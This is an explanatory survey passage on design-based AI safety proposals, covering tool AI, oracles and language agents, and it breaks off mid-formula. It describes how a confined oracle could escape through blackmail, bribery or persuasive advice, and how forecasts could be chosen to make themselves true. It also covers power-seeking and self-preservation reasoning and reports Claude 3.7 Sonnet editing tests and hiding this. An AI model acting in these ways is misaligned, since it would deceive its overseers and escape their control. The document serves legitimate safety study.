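# Language agents and earlier proposals for safe AI by design: tool AI, oracles and AI services

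## How an AI's design might keep it from becoming dangerous

A design-based safety argument is an argument that an AI system's design makes it safe, or safer than the alternatives. Writers on AI risk have proposed several such designs. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, favoured tool AI, software that works out options and leaves all action to people. Others studied oracles, systems whose only output is answers to questions. The engineer Eric Drexler described comprehensive AI services, many bounded systems with no single agent in charge. More recently, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* for language agents, programs that repeatedly call a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text) and store their goals, beliefs and plans as readable sentences. Critics found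 weaknesses in the older proposals, so one question is whether language agents share them.

### The classical worry

All these proposals respond to the same worry. People might build a very capable AI system that ends up pursuing a goal they did not intend. Because power helps with almost any goal, the system would then seek power at the expense of the people who might otherwise correct it or switch it off.

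In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses two theses to explain why an advanced AI might be dangerous. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so an intelligent machine need not be kind. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources, are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligence that values only calculating the decimals of pi. Its goal doesn't concern people, but they might get in the way as it acquires matter and energy to build more computers and calculate more decimals.

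Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned this into six premises about the years up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, that make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that understand what power over people would do for those plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
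3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do seek it but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

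Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume that human-level general AI will arrive and multiply his figures for the last four premises (0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95), which gives about 10%. They call a catastrophe in which people lose control of an AI a misalignment catastrophe, and distinguish it from one that people cause by using an AI deliberately. Design-based safety arguments are mostly about loss of control, and a malicious owner could still cause harm with an AI that did exactly as it was told.

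Carlsmith singles out power-seeking from the many ways machines can do harm because a system that seeks power would work against the people trying to contain it. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid the clean-up.

Philosophers dispute whether an AI system will seek power just because power would help it reach its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would make an agent's goals easier to reach, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by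 default?*, uses decision theory to formalize the idea that AI systems will seek power. Tarsney finds some truth in it but perhaps limited predictive use, because without knowing an agent's goals, one cannot always say which of its options gives it more power. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

Thorstad's distinction also makes it easier for a design to count as safe. The design only has to keep the system from pursuing power to a catastrophic degree, even if power would be useful to the system.

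### Three problems in training

Deep learning is the usual explanation for how an AI system could end up with a goal its makers did not intend. Programmers choose a mathematical function meant to measure success, and a learning algorithm adjusts a neural network until it does well by that measure, so they do not write the goal into the network directly. In reinforcement learning, the measure is a reward, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe three ways this leaves designers with less control than they think.

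**Reward misspecification** is training on a score that does not match what the designers wanted. In a 2017 experiment, Popov and colleagues wanted a reinforcement learner to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The system learned to flip the red brick over instead, which earned the reward without any stacking.

**Goal misgeneralization** happens when a system learns a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended goal elsewhere. It can happen even when the reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to open chests with keys in settings with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to settings with many keys and few chests, it went after keys as well as chests, as if keys were worth having for their own sake. Rewarding any outcome also rewards whatever regularly comes with it, including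 the means to it. More varied training sometimes helps, but in a maze experiment by the same researchers, the problem persisted despite some variation in where they put the prize.

**Uninterpretability** means that people cannot tell why a network does what it does by examining its internals. A single artificial neuron may store information about both dogs and cars, for instance, so people cannot work out what the network stores by examining its neurons one by one. This makes bad goals harder to find, though it does not itself cause them, and a system that had bad goals might also have reason to hide them.

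*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that punishing the symptoms of a bad goal could backfire. Power-seeking often leads to results that trainers reward, so negative feedback on the cases they catch could end up rewarding power-seeking that is discreet or happens where nobody is watching closely.

Thorstad doubts that any of this scales up to catastrophe. He argues that many of the standard examples involve very simple systems, while language models understand a great deal about what people mean by an instruction. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. The reply shows that a language model can fill in what a crude instruction leaves out, which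 no Lego-stacking system could do. It is weaker evidence about how such a system would behave if it had the means to act, because a system can correctly answer a question about its conduct and still act differently.

### Three senses of "agent"

The classical worry is about agents, but people in the debate mean different things by the word. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic AI systems, begins by acknowledging that there is no widely accepted definition. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities instead of ranking agents on a single scale. These include goal-directedness, planning, learning and autonomy, and a system can have each to a greater or lesser degree.

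Arguments about safe designs mainly use three senses of the word "agent". A system may be an agent because its outputs change the world without a person carrying them out. It may be an agent because it searches over plans, comparing their predicted results before it chooses one. Or it may be an agent because it has lasting goals of its own, which it keeps from one task to the next instead of receiving them with each request. Some simple machines are agents in one of these senses but not in another.

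| | Acts on the world | Searches over plans | Has lasting goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, it switches the heating | No | Hardly: one setting, which a person chose |
| Route planner | No, it displays a route | Yes | No, the destination lasts for one request |
| Chess program that searches through moves | Only on the board | Yes | No, its aim reaches no further than the game |
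| Chess network that moves at once | Only on the board | No | No, its aim reaches no further than the game |

Some of these entries are open to argument. *Agents and Devices* (2018) discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a thermostat is the simplest artefact one can sensibly describe as having a goal. "If it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Carlsmith excludes thermostats because they do nothing close to planning. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a different test, defining an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if its heater were rewired to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring,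 so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. According to the paper, most systems produced by reinforcement learning also fail alone but pass together with their training process, because they stop adapting once training ends. This makes it harder to judge a system from a description of the finished product alone, since much of the goal-directedness may come from the training.

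The route planner seems the safest machine in the table, but its safety depends on how it chooses what to display. On Carlsmith's account, a program that merely generates plans is not an agentic planner, but a program that can only answer questions may be one if it picks its answers to promote some objective. An ordinary route planner ranks routes by travel time, while another might choose which route to show by predicting how the driver would react to it. The driver could not tell from the screen which kind of planner it was.

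Removing explicit search from an AI does not by itself remove its skilled pursuit of an outcome. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a chess program that searches explicitly through a tree of possible moves with a neural network that proposes a move instantly, having learned in training to do something like planning implicitly. The paper counts a chess-playing AI as goal-directed because the AI prefers winning to losing. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, has a component that can play at a high level without tree search. These programs are harmless largely because they know so little. Carlsmith points out that AlphaGo's model of the world covers only the Go board.

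Bostrom's pi-calculating machine is an agent in all three senses, and his reasoning draws on this. He argues that an agent has a motive to preserve itself only if its goal extends some way into the future, because otherwise it gains nothing by continuing to exist. This motive does not depend on who chose the goal. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of present AI systems and leave the systems only the sub-goals and plans, but a goal set by people can last as long as one the system chose itself and give it the same reasons to acquire resources. An AI can also act on the world without a robot body or an internet connection. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI confined to an isolated computer can still do so through the people who operate it.

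For most of this debate, an agent can be defined as a system that selects and carries out actions to bring about some outcome. This definition doesn't specify how the system selects its actions or how long its goals last, so those details have to be added wherever an argument depends on them.

### The common form of the argument

Tool AI, oracles, AI services and language agents are engineered quite differently, but the arguments for their safety share a form. D will stand for the proposed design.

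1. Systems of design D lack some dangerous property, or have some safeguard.
2. Without that property, or with that safeguard, a misalignment catastrophe is unlikely.
3. D is capable enough for people to use it in place of riskier designs.
4. The systems that people build and use in practice will remain instances of D.

If all four premises hold, a misalignment catastrophe is unlikely. Premises 1 and 2 alone would show only that a safe kind of machine is possible, and a catastrophe could still happen if everyone built another kind.

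The "Scientist AI" proposed by Bengio and colleagues is a recent example that fits the form easily. One part of the system generates theories to explain observations, and another estimates how probable a given answer to a question is. For premise 1, they claim that such a system has no persistent goals and can do nothing except compute probabilities. For premise 2, they argue that dangerous agency depends on a range of possible actions, goal-directedness and intelligence, and that removing any one of these is enough to mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. (Since agency comes in degrees, they restrict two of the three.) For premise 3, they expect the system to speed up scientific research and to serve as a check on the actions of other AIs. They treat premise 4 as something people would have to secure. A user could keep asking the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal,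 carry out the answers with a little outside code, and feed the results back in. The whole arrangement would then be an agent, even though the Scientist AI itself had not changed. Bengio and colleagues propose technical guardrails against this and add that law and international agreement would also be needed.

Language agents act, plan, and can keep a goal for as long as it stays in their files. The proposed safeguard is that people can read the goal and the plan.

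Three objections recur in the literature. The first, against premise 1, is hidden agency, meaning goal pursuit within or across a system that the description of its design does not reveal. The route planner that chooses its display for the effect on the driver is a small example. The second, against premise 3, is competition. Bengio and colleagues argue that rivalry between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems, and a safe design that does less, or works more slowly, may lose out. The third, against premise 4, is that what D becomes depends on how developers train it and what users connect it to. The last two objections can be hard to tell apart in practice. Premise 3 fails when people build something other than D, and premise 4 fails when they start from D and change it until the original argument no longer applies. There is also an objection to premise 2, that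 a catastrophe might happen without any agent pursuing it.

The four premises also have to be true of the same design, D. An advocate can make premise 1 nearly certain by describing the design very strictly, say as a system with no memory, no access to other software and a person checking every output. But stricter conditions limit the jobs the system can do, which gives its owners more reason to relax them. An advocate who loosens the description to make premise 3 believable then needs a new argument for premise 1.

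## Tool AI: software that proposes plans and leaves action to people

Karnofsky developed the idea of tool AI while criticizing the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute expected powerful AI to be an agent with goals, and it wanted to work out how to make those goals "friendly". Karnofsky thought people might not need to build the agent. He argued this by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who valued the institute's work, in an exchange published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). The following year he wrote an essay about the institute. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the essay's second objection, that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

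### Reporting a plan instead of carrying it out

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change a setting and get another. The program has no incentive to deceive the driver, because its goal isn't to get the car anywhere. Karnofsky imagined the same arrangement for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software at least as capable as people across all subjects. The user would state a goal, look at the proposed plan and its predicted results, add constraints and ask again.

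He put the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions:

- **Tool:** (1) Work out which action A would maximize some parameter P, given the existing data D. (2) Show people the result in a form they can follow, including A, its likely intermediate effects and other actions that score well.
- **Agent:** (1) Work out A in the same way. (2) Carry out A.

A tool plans in the same way as an agent, so it can find equally good plans. Wherever programmers can separate planning from execution, they can have the software display its plan instead of carrying it out. Karnofsky claimed that this is possible for nearly all existing software. IBM's Watson, for instance, spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead list its candidate answers with a score beside each. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence in general can be divided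 this way, because a planner has to consider and score actions before it performs any. He thought it a category error to describe a tool as wanting anything, because neither its planning step nor its display step is an instruction to bring about a high value of P.

Tool AI is meant to let people see a bad plan before anyone acts on it. They can then correct the program and try again, and learn from experience which of its plans to trust. Karnofsky thought such a tool might even solve the problem of designing safe agents, and so make the institute's earlier work obsolete.

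He told Tallinn that it would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, including superweapons. His safety claim covers only loss of control, and he expected well-meaning owners to accept checks on themselves.

In the emails Karnofsky called his design a form of oracle, but in the essay he distinguished the two. He read existing work on oracles as describing either an agent with its own goals that people try to confine, or an AI with a carefully designed goal of answering helpfully. In his view, a tool needs neither confinement nor carefully designed goals, because it has no goals. If an oracle is any system that only outputs answers, a tool is an oracle for questions of the form "how can I achieve this?"

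### The pseudocode, line by line

Karnofsky wrote the design out for Tallinn as pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program.

1. `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input());` The program turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. Karnofsky assumed that it would be about as good as a person at understanding what a speaker wants.
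2. `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions` This starts a loop that goes through a fixed list of actions one at a time.
3. `$action_outcome = prediction_function($action,$data);` The program predicts what the action would lead to, using a fixed body of data larger than any person could process.
4. `$utility = utility_function($action_outcome);` It scores the predicted outcome by the user's rule.
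5. `if ($utility > $leading_utility)` If the score beats the best so far, the program stores this action as the new leader.
6. `report($leading_action);` When the loop ends, the program displays the winning action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and assumptions.

In symbols, the program finds the action *a* that maximizes *U*(*F*(*a*, *D*)), where *F* is the prediction function, *D* the data and *U* the user's scoring rule. Replacing the last line with an instruction to carry out the action would turn the program into an agent. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He pictured it as the human method of prediction, copied onto better hardware.

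Tallinn worried about that function because it performs all the difficult reasoning, and he compared it to a rug with every potential problem swept under it. He suggested that a powerful system given a very hard question, such as an unsolved problem in mathematics, might take over more hardware to answer it. Karnofsky replied that the function is only a calculation, and that comparing several actions requires estimating their consequences without performing them. Karnofsky is right about the program as written, since nothing in it acquires hardware. Tallinn doubted that something with the abilities of an AGI would be such a function, and the sketch doesn't show whether he was right. Later writers made this doubt more specific by proposing that training could leave goals inside the network that makes the predictions.

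Tallinn also pointed out that undoing the design would take very little code. Someone could write a short "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends it. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless somebody connects it to the car, which he called neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. Tallinn saw a chance of under 10%, and probably under 1%, that the first AGI would be a tool, would have no harmful side effects, and would never help anyone create a different kind of AGI. Karnofsky thought they disagreed mainly about how to handle uncertainty and how people would use such a program, and much less about computer science.

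Other critics objected that a tool may need more data to score its options well, and that gathering data is a way of acting on the world. Karnofsky answered that the tool takes its data set D as fixed, perhaps with a short list of harmless ways to look things up. If more data would help, the tool displays a proposal for collecting it and a person decides. This deals with the objection, but he also suggested that people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. A tool that collects its own data without review is acting, so the objection partly applies again.

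### Yudkowsky's four unexplained components

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, allowed that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design. His complaint in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) was that the idea sounds simple only while it stays in English. He found four "magical" components in the pseudocode, by which he meant parts whose working nobody had explained:

- an understanding of what the user wants;
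- a model of the world that predicts what actions will lead to;
- a planner that finds a good action without checking every possible one;
- a way of explaining the result to the user.

An agent would need the first three as well. Yudkowsky's point about them was that building a tool would take much the same expertise as building a friendly agent. That is a reason to employ his institute, but it does little to show whether tools are safer.

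A tool that misunderstands its user's aim does less harm than an agent that does. In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers a request to prevent human suffering. An agent might kill everyone, while a tool would put "kill all humans" on a list from which the user could choose something else. Armstrong expects a real list to be much worse, with pages of ways to kill or lobotomize people and perhaps no acceptable option. But even that list would be useful, because people could correct the program's understanding and run it again. A mistake in the program's world model is harder to spot, since the predictions it displays would contain the same mistake, though a person still has a chance to object.

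Yudkowsky brings in the Rubik's Cube when he discusses the planner. The second line of the pseudocode loops over every possible action, which no real planner can do. Google Maps, for example, doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky would start such a program with A*, a standard method that estimates the remaining distance to decide which roads to explore first. If A* was too slow, he would use a faster variant that guarantees only a route within a known factor of the best. The route on the screen then depends partly on the shortcuts in the search.

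Anyone can calculate exactly what a sequence of turns will do to a Rubik's Cube. But there is no perfect measure of how far one position is from another, so finding the shortest solution is very hard. By Yudkowsky's account, researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. He concludes that a general planner's answers will depend on which plans its search can easily produce, as well as on what the user asked for. He also concludes that a faster copy of human planning won't be enough to do better than humanity. People got down to 20 moves by inventing a new kind of program, so a planner that outdid them would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

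This is a good objection to the pseudocode, and it makes Karnofsky's picture of a copied human prediction method less believable. But it applies equally to the planner inside an agent, and it gives no reason to think a tool with an imperfect search would mislead anyone, since a program that finds only the fourth-best route still just displays it.

A tool's safety depends on people judging its plans, so its explanations matter. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might recommend moving a pawn, but the full reason is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. A planner might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people couldn't check by thought alone that the protein folds as predicted. Biologists could make the protein and test it, but that approach wouldn't work for a plan whose bad effects appear only when it is too late to stop. Yudkowsky expects users to tire of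 taking answers on faith and to ask for plans they can understand. Once programmers add understandability to the rule for scoring plans, the program chooses explanations by predicting how they will change the user's beliefs.

### Choosing a plan and choosing what to display

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is near and unavoidable, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and so counts as a success by the program's measure.

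Whether this could happen depends on what the program scores. Karnofsky's pseudocode scores plans by their predicted outcome if people carry them out, then displays the best one. It might well rank killing the patient first, because that is cheap, but it would display that plan and the patient would refuse. The program in Viliam_Bur's example scores displays by what the patient will do after reading them, like the route planner that chooses its display for the effect on the driver. The example is therefore an objection only to tools that optimize their effect on the user, not to the tool idea itself. Requiring such a tool to be accurate wouldn't help much, since the prediction of death came true. Scoring it on good results alone could favour a false statement that led people to do something useful.

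A program meant to score plans can end up scoring the display of plans instead, without anyone intending it. As one commenter on Karnofsky's objection noticed, the pseudocode doesn't specify whether the prediction function assumes that people carry out the action or only that the program recommends it. Users will also want realistic plans, and a plan is realistic only if people would go through with it. Armstrong imagines a plan for killing everyone that begins with Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. People would stop after the first couple of deaths, so the plan would fail, and a program whose plans depend on people's cooperation would rank it low. The plans that survive the ranking, which Armstrong calls seductive, are ones that nobody wants to stop, at least until it is too late. Discarding every plan that people would abandon is enough to select for seductive plans, even if the program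 has no wish to seduce anyone.

Armstrong adds that the standard for a good summary can go wrong in the same way as an agent's goal. If a summary counts as good when people in the future would agree that it was, "cure all humans" might pass as a summary of a plan to kill everyone, depending on how the programmers define agreement.

Karnofsky offered a remedy in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, where he restated his proposal using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal general agent. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form by one fixed method, and answer questions about its effects by another. No utility function would drive either method, and the program would contain no procedure for carrying out the policy. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, carry it out by other means, and automate more only after many successful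 rounds.

Yudkowsky answered that AIXI was unsuitable. It predicts its future sense data by combining a vast number of programs that nobody can interpret, so it has no readable account of the outside world to print. Any method of printing would also need a way to select what to mention. Suppose one plan for getting someone's grandmother out of a burning house destroys her music collection and another spares it. A helpful report would mention the music, but only a program with information about people caring about music would include it, and a report of every physical effect would be endless. He thought a fixed translation of a superhuman planner's reasoning would be hard, though he didn't rule it out. Karnofsky replied that ordinary software had solved such problems many times. He said he couldn't have followed a printout of Google Maps's calculations, but the map on the screen makes their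 result easy to understand.

A fixed method of display blocks the cheapest-cure failure as long as the scoring ignores the user's reaction, and Yudkowsky's reply doesn't show that such a method is impossible. But it will explain some plans badly, and users will then have to reject those plans or trust them blindly. If programmers instead tune the explanations until users understand or approve, they bring the users' reactions back into the scoring. Programmers avoid this choice if the tool's plans are simple enough for a fixed display to explain well. Driving directions are that simple, but a programme of medical research might not be.

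### Tools that recommend becoming agents

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong argued that a tool might propose its own conversion into an agent. Suppose a user asks for the best realistic plan within their resources, such as money, energy and social influence. The best plans use those resources most efficiently, and the AI is itself a resource, which may be much more capable than anything else the user has. So for almost any goal, the highest-scoring plan may be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect, or the plan could arrange for people to keep consulting the AI and following its advice, with much the same result.

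The argument doesn't support the word "want" in the title. A program that ranks "run this software as an agent" first has nothing to gain if the user follows the suggestion, and the user can decline. Armstrong suggests that the tool might also conceal this part of the plan, depending on its preferences. But a program that displayed misleading information to get an outcome it preferred would already be an agent, so that case can't show how a tool becomes one. One commenter objected that tools are passive by default, and that an instruction to do something and then stop would leave no agent running. Armstrong replied that a program can suggest a plan and stop even when the plan is to build an agent.

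His reply doesn't answer a more modest argument, which needs no hidden motive. People who follow the highest-ranked plan may end up building an agent, and if the plan is long they may not notice. Programmers could remove such plans from the list of possible actions, but the plans would be hard to define because so much useful work consists of running software. Armstrong said he could construct a toy case in which the tool's best plan was to become an agent, and that the real question was how far the case would generalize. Another commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Karnofsky suggested this kind of gradual change for data collection when he proposed dropping the human review one step at a time.

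Karnofsky also expected AGI to be a tool by default, because he thought nearly all software was. Yudkowsky replied that the software people notice is the small part that interacts with them. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without human approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Getting human approval often takes more time and effort than it is worth, a point Gwern Branwen later wrote an essay about. Karnofsky had a separate answer about people who would build agents in a race for power. Yudkowsky's examples are evidence against the prediction that people will keep to tools, but they don't show whether tools are safer.

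### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky revised his view in 2016, in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written at the funder Open Philanthropy. He reports that he had learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning. He now thought that with reinforcement learning, an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Both methods also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results. In 2012 he had recognized both possibilities but thought them unlikely. He had also noticed that AI researchers responding to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* didn't use the tool–agent distinction against it, which made him doubt that the distinction was as important as he had believed.

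He wrote that the tool approach still had potential, but that he saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. His stated reasons concern the assumption that programmers write the planning step and can choose what the program does with the resulting plan. They don't include the cheapest-cure example or Armstrong's argument. When a reinforcement learner goes straight from observations to actions, nobody has written a separate planning step whose result a program could display.

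Yudkowsky now also bases his case against tool AI on how AIs are trained. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, argues that developers grow AIs instead of crafting them, and that AIs trained to be more effective tend to behave more like agents. One of its examples is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers directly or by changing the tests, and some users said that it hid this from them. Neither its users nor its developers had asked for this behavior. But developers had already given the model the ability to edit files, so the example is weaker evidence about a program that can only display a plan. The supplement also notes that AI companies are building agents on purpose because their customers want them.

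### Tool AI as controllable AI

Two physicists at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, have revived the term with a different meaning. One of them, Max Tegmark, defines tool AI in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He counts self-driving cars and current military AI as tools, but excludes AGI until somebody learns how to control it. He wants governments to approve AI systems as they approve aircraft and medicines, with numerical limits on failure. He compares this to the limit for jet engines, which he gives as a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour.

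In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent the development of systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the highest human level, partly by capping the computing power that developers may use. Tool AI covers the remaining systems, provided their developers make them controllable to a degree that matches their abilities. Aguirre says that being a tool doesn't make a system safe. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he treats systems with only one of the three properties as the least worrying, and those with two as more useful but riskier. He wants people to stay central to important decisions, and anything autonomous to come with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

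These definitions sort the same machines differently from Karnofsky's.

| | Karnofsky: does it only display plans? | Tegmark: can people control it? | Aguirre: does it lack at least one of the three properties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route display | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Self-driving car | Agent | Tool | Tool, because it is narrow |
| Superhuman general planner that only displays plans | Tool | Not until someone can show how to control it | Tool, because it is not autonomous, but a riskier one |
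| Superhuman general system that carries out its own plans | Agent | Not until someone can show how to control it | Not a tool |

In 2011 Karnofsky gave connecting a map program to a car as an example of something a sensible person wouldn't do, whereas Tegmark now counts self-driving cars as tools. Karnofsky defined a tool by the program's last step, which a programmer could check by reading the code. Tegmark's definition requires showing that people can control a system before calling it a tool. This makes "tool AI is controllable" true by definition, and the hard part is showing that a particular system qualifies.

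Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes one way of doing that work. Developers would use powerful neural networks to discover algorithms, then deploy ordinary code with a mathematical proof of its properties rather than the networks themselves. In his group's tests, AI systems produced code with such proofs 82% of the time in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but only 44% of the time in Rust and 27% in Lean. A proof covers only the properties that someone has stated formally. It could show that an off-switch works, but proving that a plan is good for people would first require a formal statement of what that means. Yudkowsky objected to Karnofsky in 2012 that nobody had one.

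## Oracles: systems that only answer questions

An oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. The LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to Bostrom. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied the idea in *Thinking inside the box* because making superintelligent systems safe in general had proved considerably harder than expected. An oracle seems easier to make safe because it can't move money or run machines, and people decide what to do with each answer. Even so, the three found considerable challenges and criticized various methods of controlling an oracle.

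Much depends on what produces the answers. Writers have used the word for three different machines:

- A **confined agent** has its own goals about the world. People keep it in a "box" and let it do nothing except answer.
- An **answering agent** has the goal of answering well, usually because its makers reward good answers. It picks each answer for the reward that will follow.
- A **pure predictor** works out how probable something is, given the evidence. It has no goal about the world, and it doesn't compare what would happen after one answer with what would happen after another.

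An oracle that is a confined agent is supposed to be safe because of its box, an answering agent because of its reward, and a pure predictor because it has no goal. Karnofsky meant his tool to be neither kind of agent.

### Influence through answers

Even a perfectly confined oracle must send out answers, and it might use them to get free. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, list ways a skilled oracle might do this, including feigned benevolence, bribery, blackmail, and advice that slowly changes the world until somebody releases it. They also mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the oracle players talked their way out surprisingly often. A role-playing game is weak evidence about a real laboratory, but a real oracle might be more persuasive than the human players were.

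An agent that only answers questions may also have reasons to escape. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that an escaped oracle could get more computing power and perhaps control which questions people ask it. Since an oracle might also lie, Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* building several slightly different ones and comparing their answers. This would catch a lie that only one of them told, but not an answer that came true only because the oracle gave it.

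### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's forecast of whether a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors leave their money in the bank, and it has a 5% chance of failing. If the forecast is 50% or higher, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance is 98%. Forecasts of 5% and 98% are therefore both self-consistent, meaning that they are still correct once people have read them.

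Suppose also that the oracle's makers score it by squared error. They write down 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, subtract the forecast, and square the difference. This is a proper scoring rule. As long as forecasts don't affect events, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real belief. If a self-consistent forecast is *p*, the bank fails with probability *p*, which costs (1 − *p*)², and survives with probability 1 − *p*, which costs *p*². The expected loss is

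*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

That comes to 0.0475 for the forecast of 0.05 and 0.0196 for the forecast of 0.98. No other forecast has an expected loss as low as 0.0196.

| Published forecast | What depositors do | Actual chance of failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Stay | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.20 | Stay | 0.05 | 0.0700 |
| 0.60 | Withdraw | 0.98 | 0.1640 |
| 0.98 | Withdraw | 0.98 | 0.0196 |

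An oracle that picks the forecast with the lowest expected loss therefore announces 98%, and the bank almost certainly fails. The oracle has no goal involving banks and has reported nothing false. Its forecast determines whether the bank fails or survives, and a nearly certain failure is easier to predict than a survival that is only 95% likely. Its makers wouldn't find the problem by checking its past forecasts, because those would be very accurate.

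An oracle of this kind may not even be accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that the best-scoring forecast is generally not self-consistent. In their own bank example, the chance of a run changes smoothly with the forecast:

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The self-consistent forecasts here are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. For any forecast *p*, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

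*f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)) + (*p* − *f*(*p*))².

The left-hand part measures how unpredictable the outcome is once people have read the forecast, and the right-hand part measures how far the forecast is from the actual probability. A forecaster can therefore lower its expected loss by giving a less accurate forecast that makes the outcome more predictable. With this formula, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected loss of 0.09. Announcing a run as certain cuts the loss to 0.054, although the actual chance of a run is then 94.6%.

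Oesterheld and colleagues show that any strictly proper scoring rule can fail in this way, even where only one forecast is self-consistent and the world dampens the forecaster's influence. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that bring the best forecast as close as they like to a self-consistent one, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible with more than two possible outcomes. Self-consistency also wouldn't save the bank in the newspaper example, because a forecast of 0.98 is self-consistent.

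### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke work from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that an oracle maximizes its reward, that at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release, and that release brings the highest possible reward. Such an oracle will give an answer that leads to its release. If its makers switched it off before anyone read its answer, it could not benefit from persuading them, but it would also have no reason to answer usefully.

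Their counterfactual oracle gets around this by hiding a small random share of the answers. When an answer is hidden, which they call an erasure, no person ever sees it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. When there is no erasure, the oracle is off before people read the answer, and its reward is zero. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

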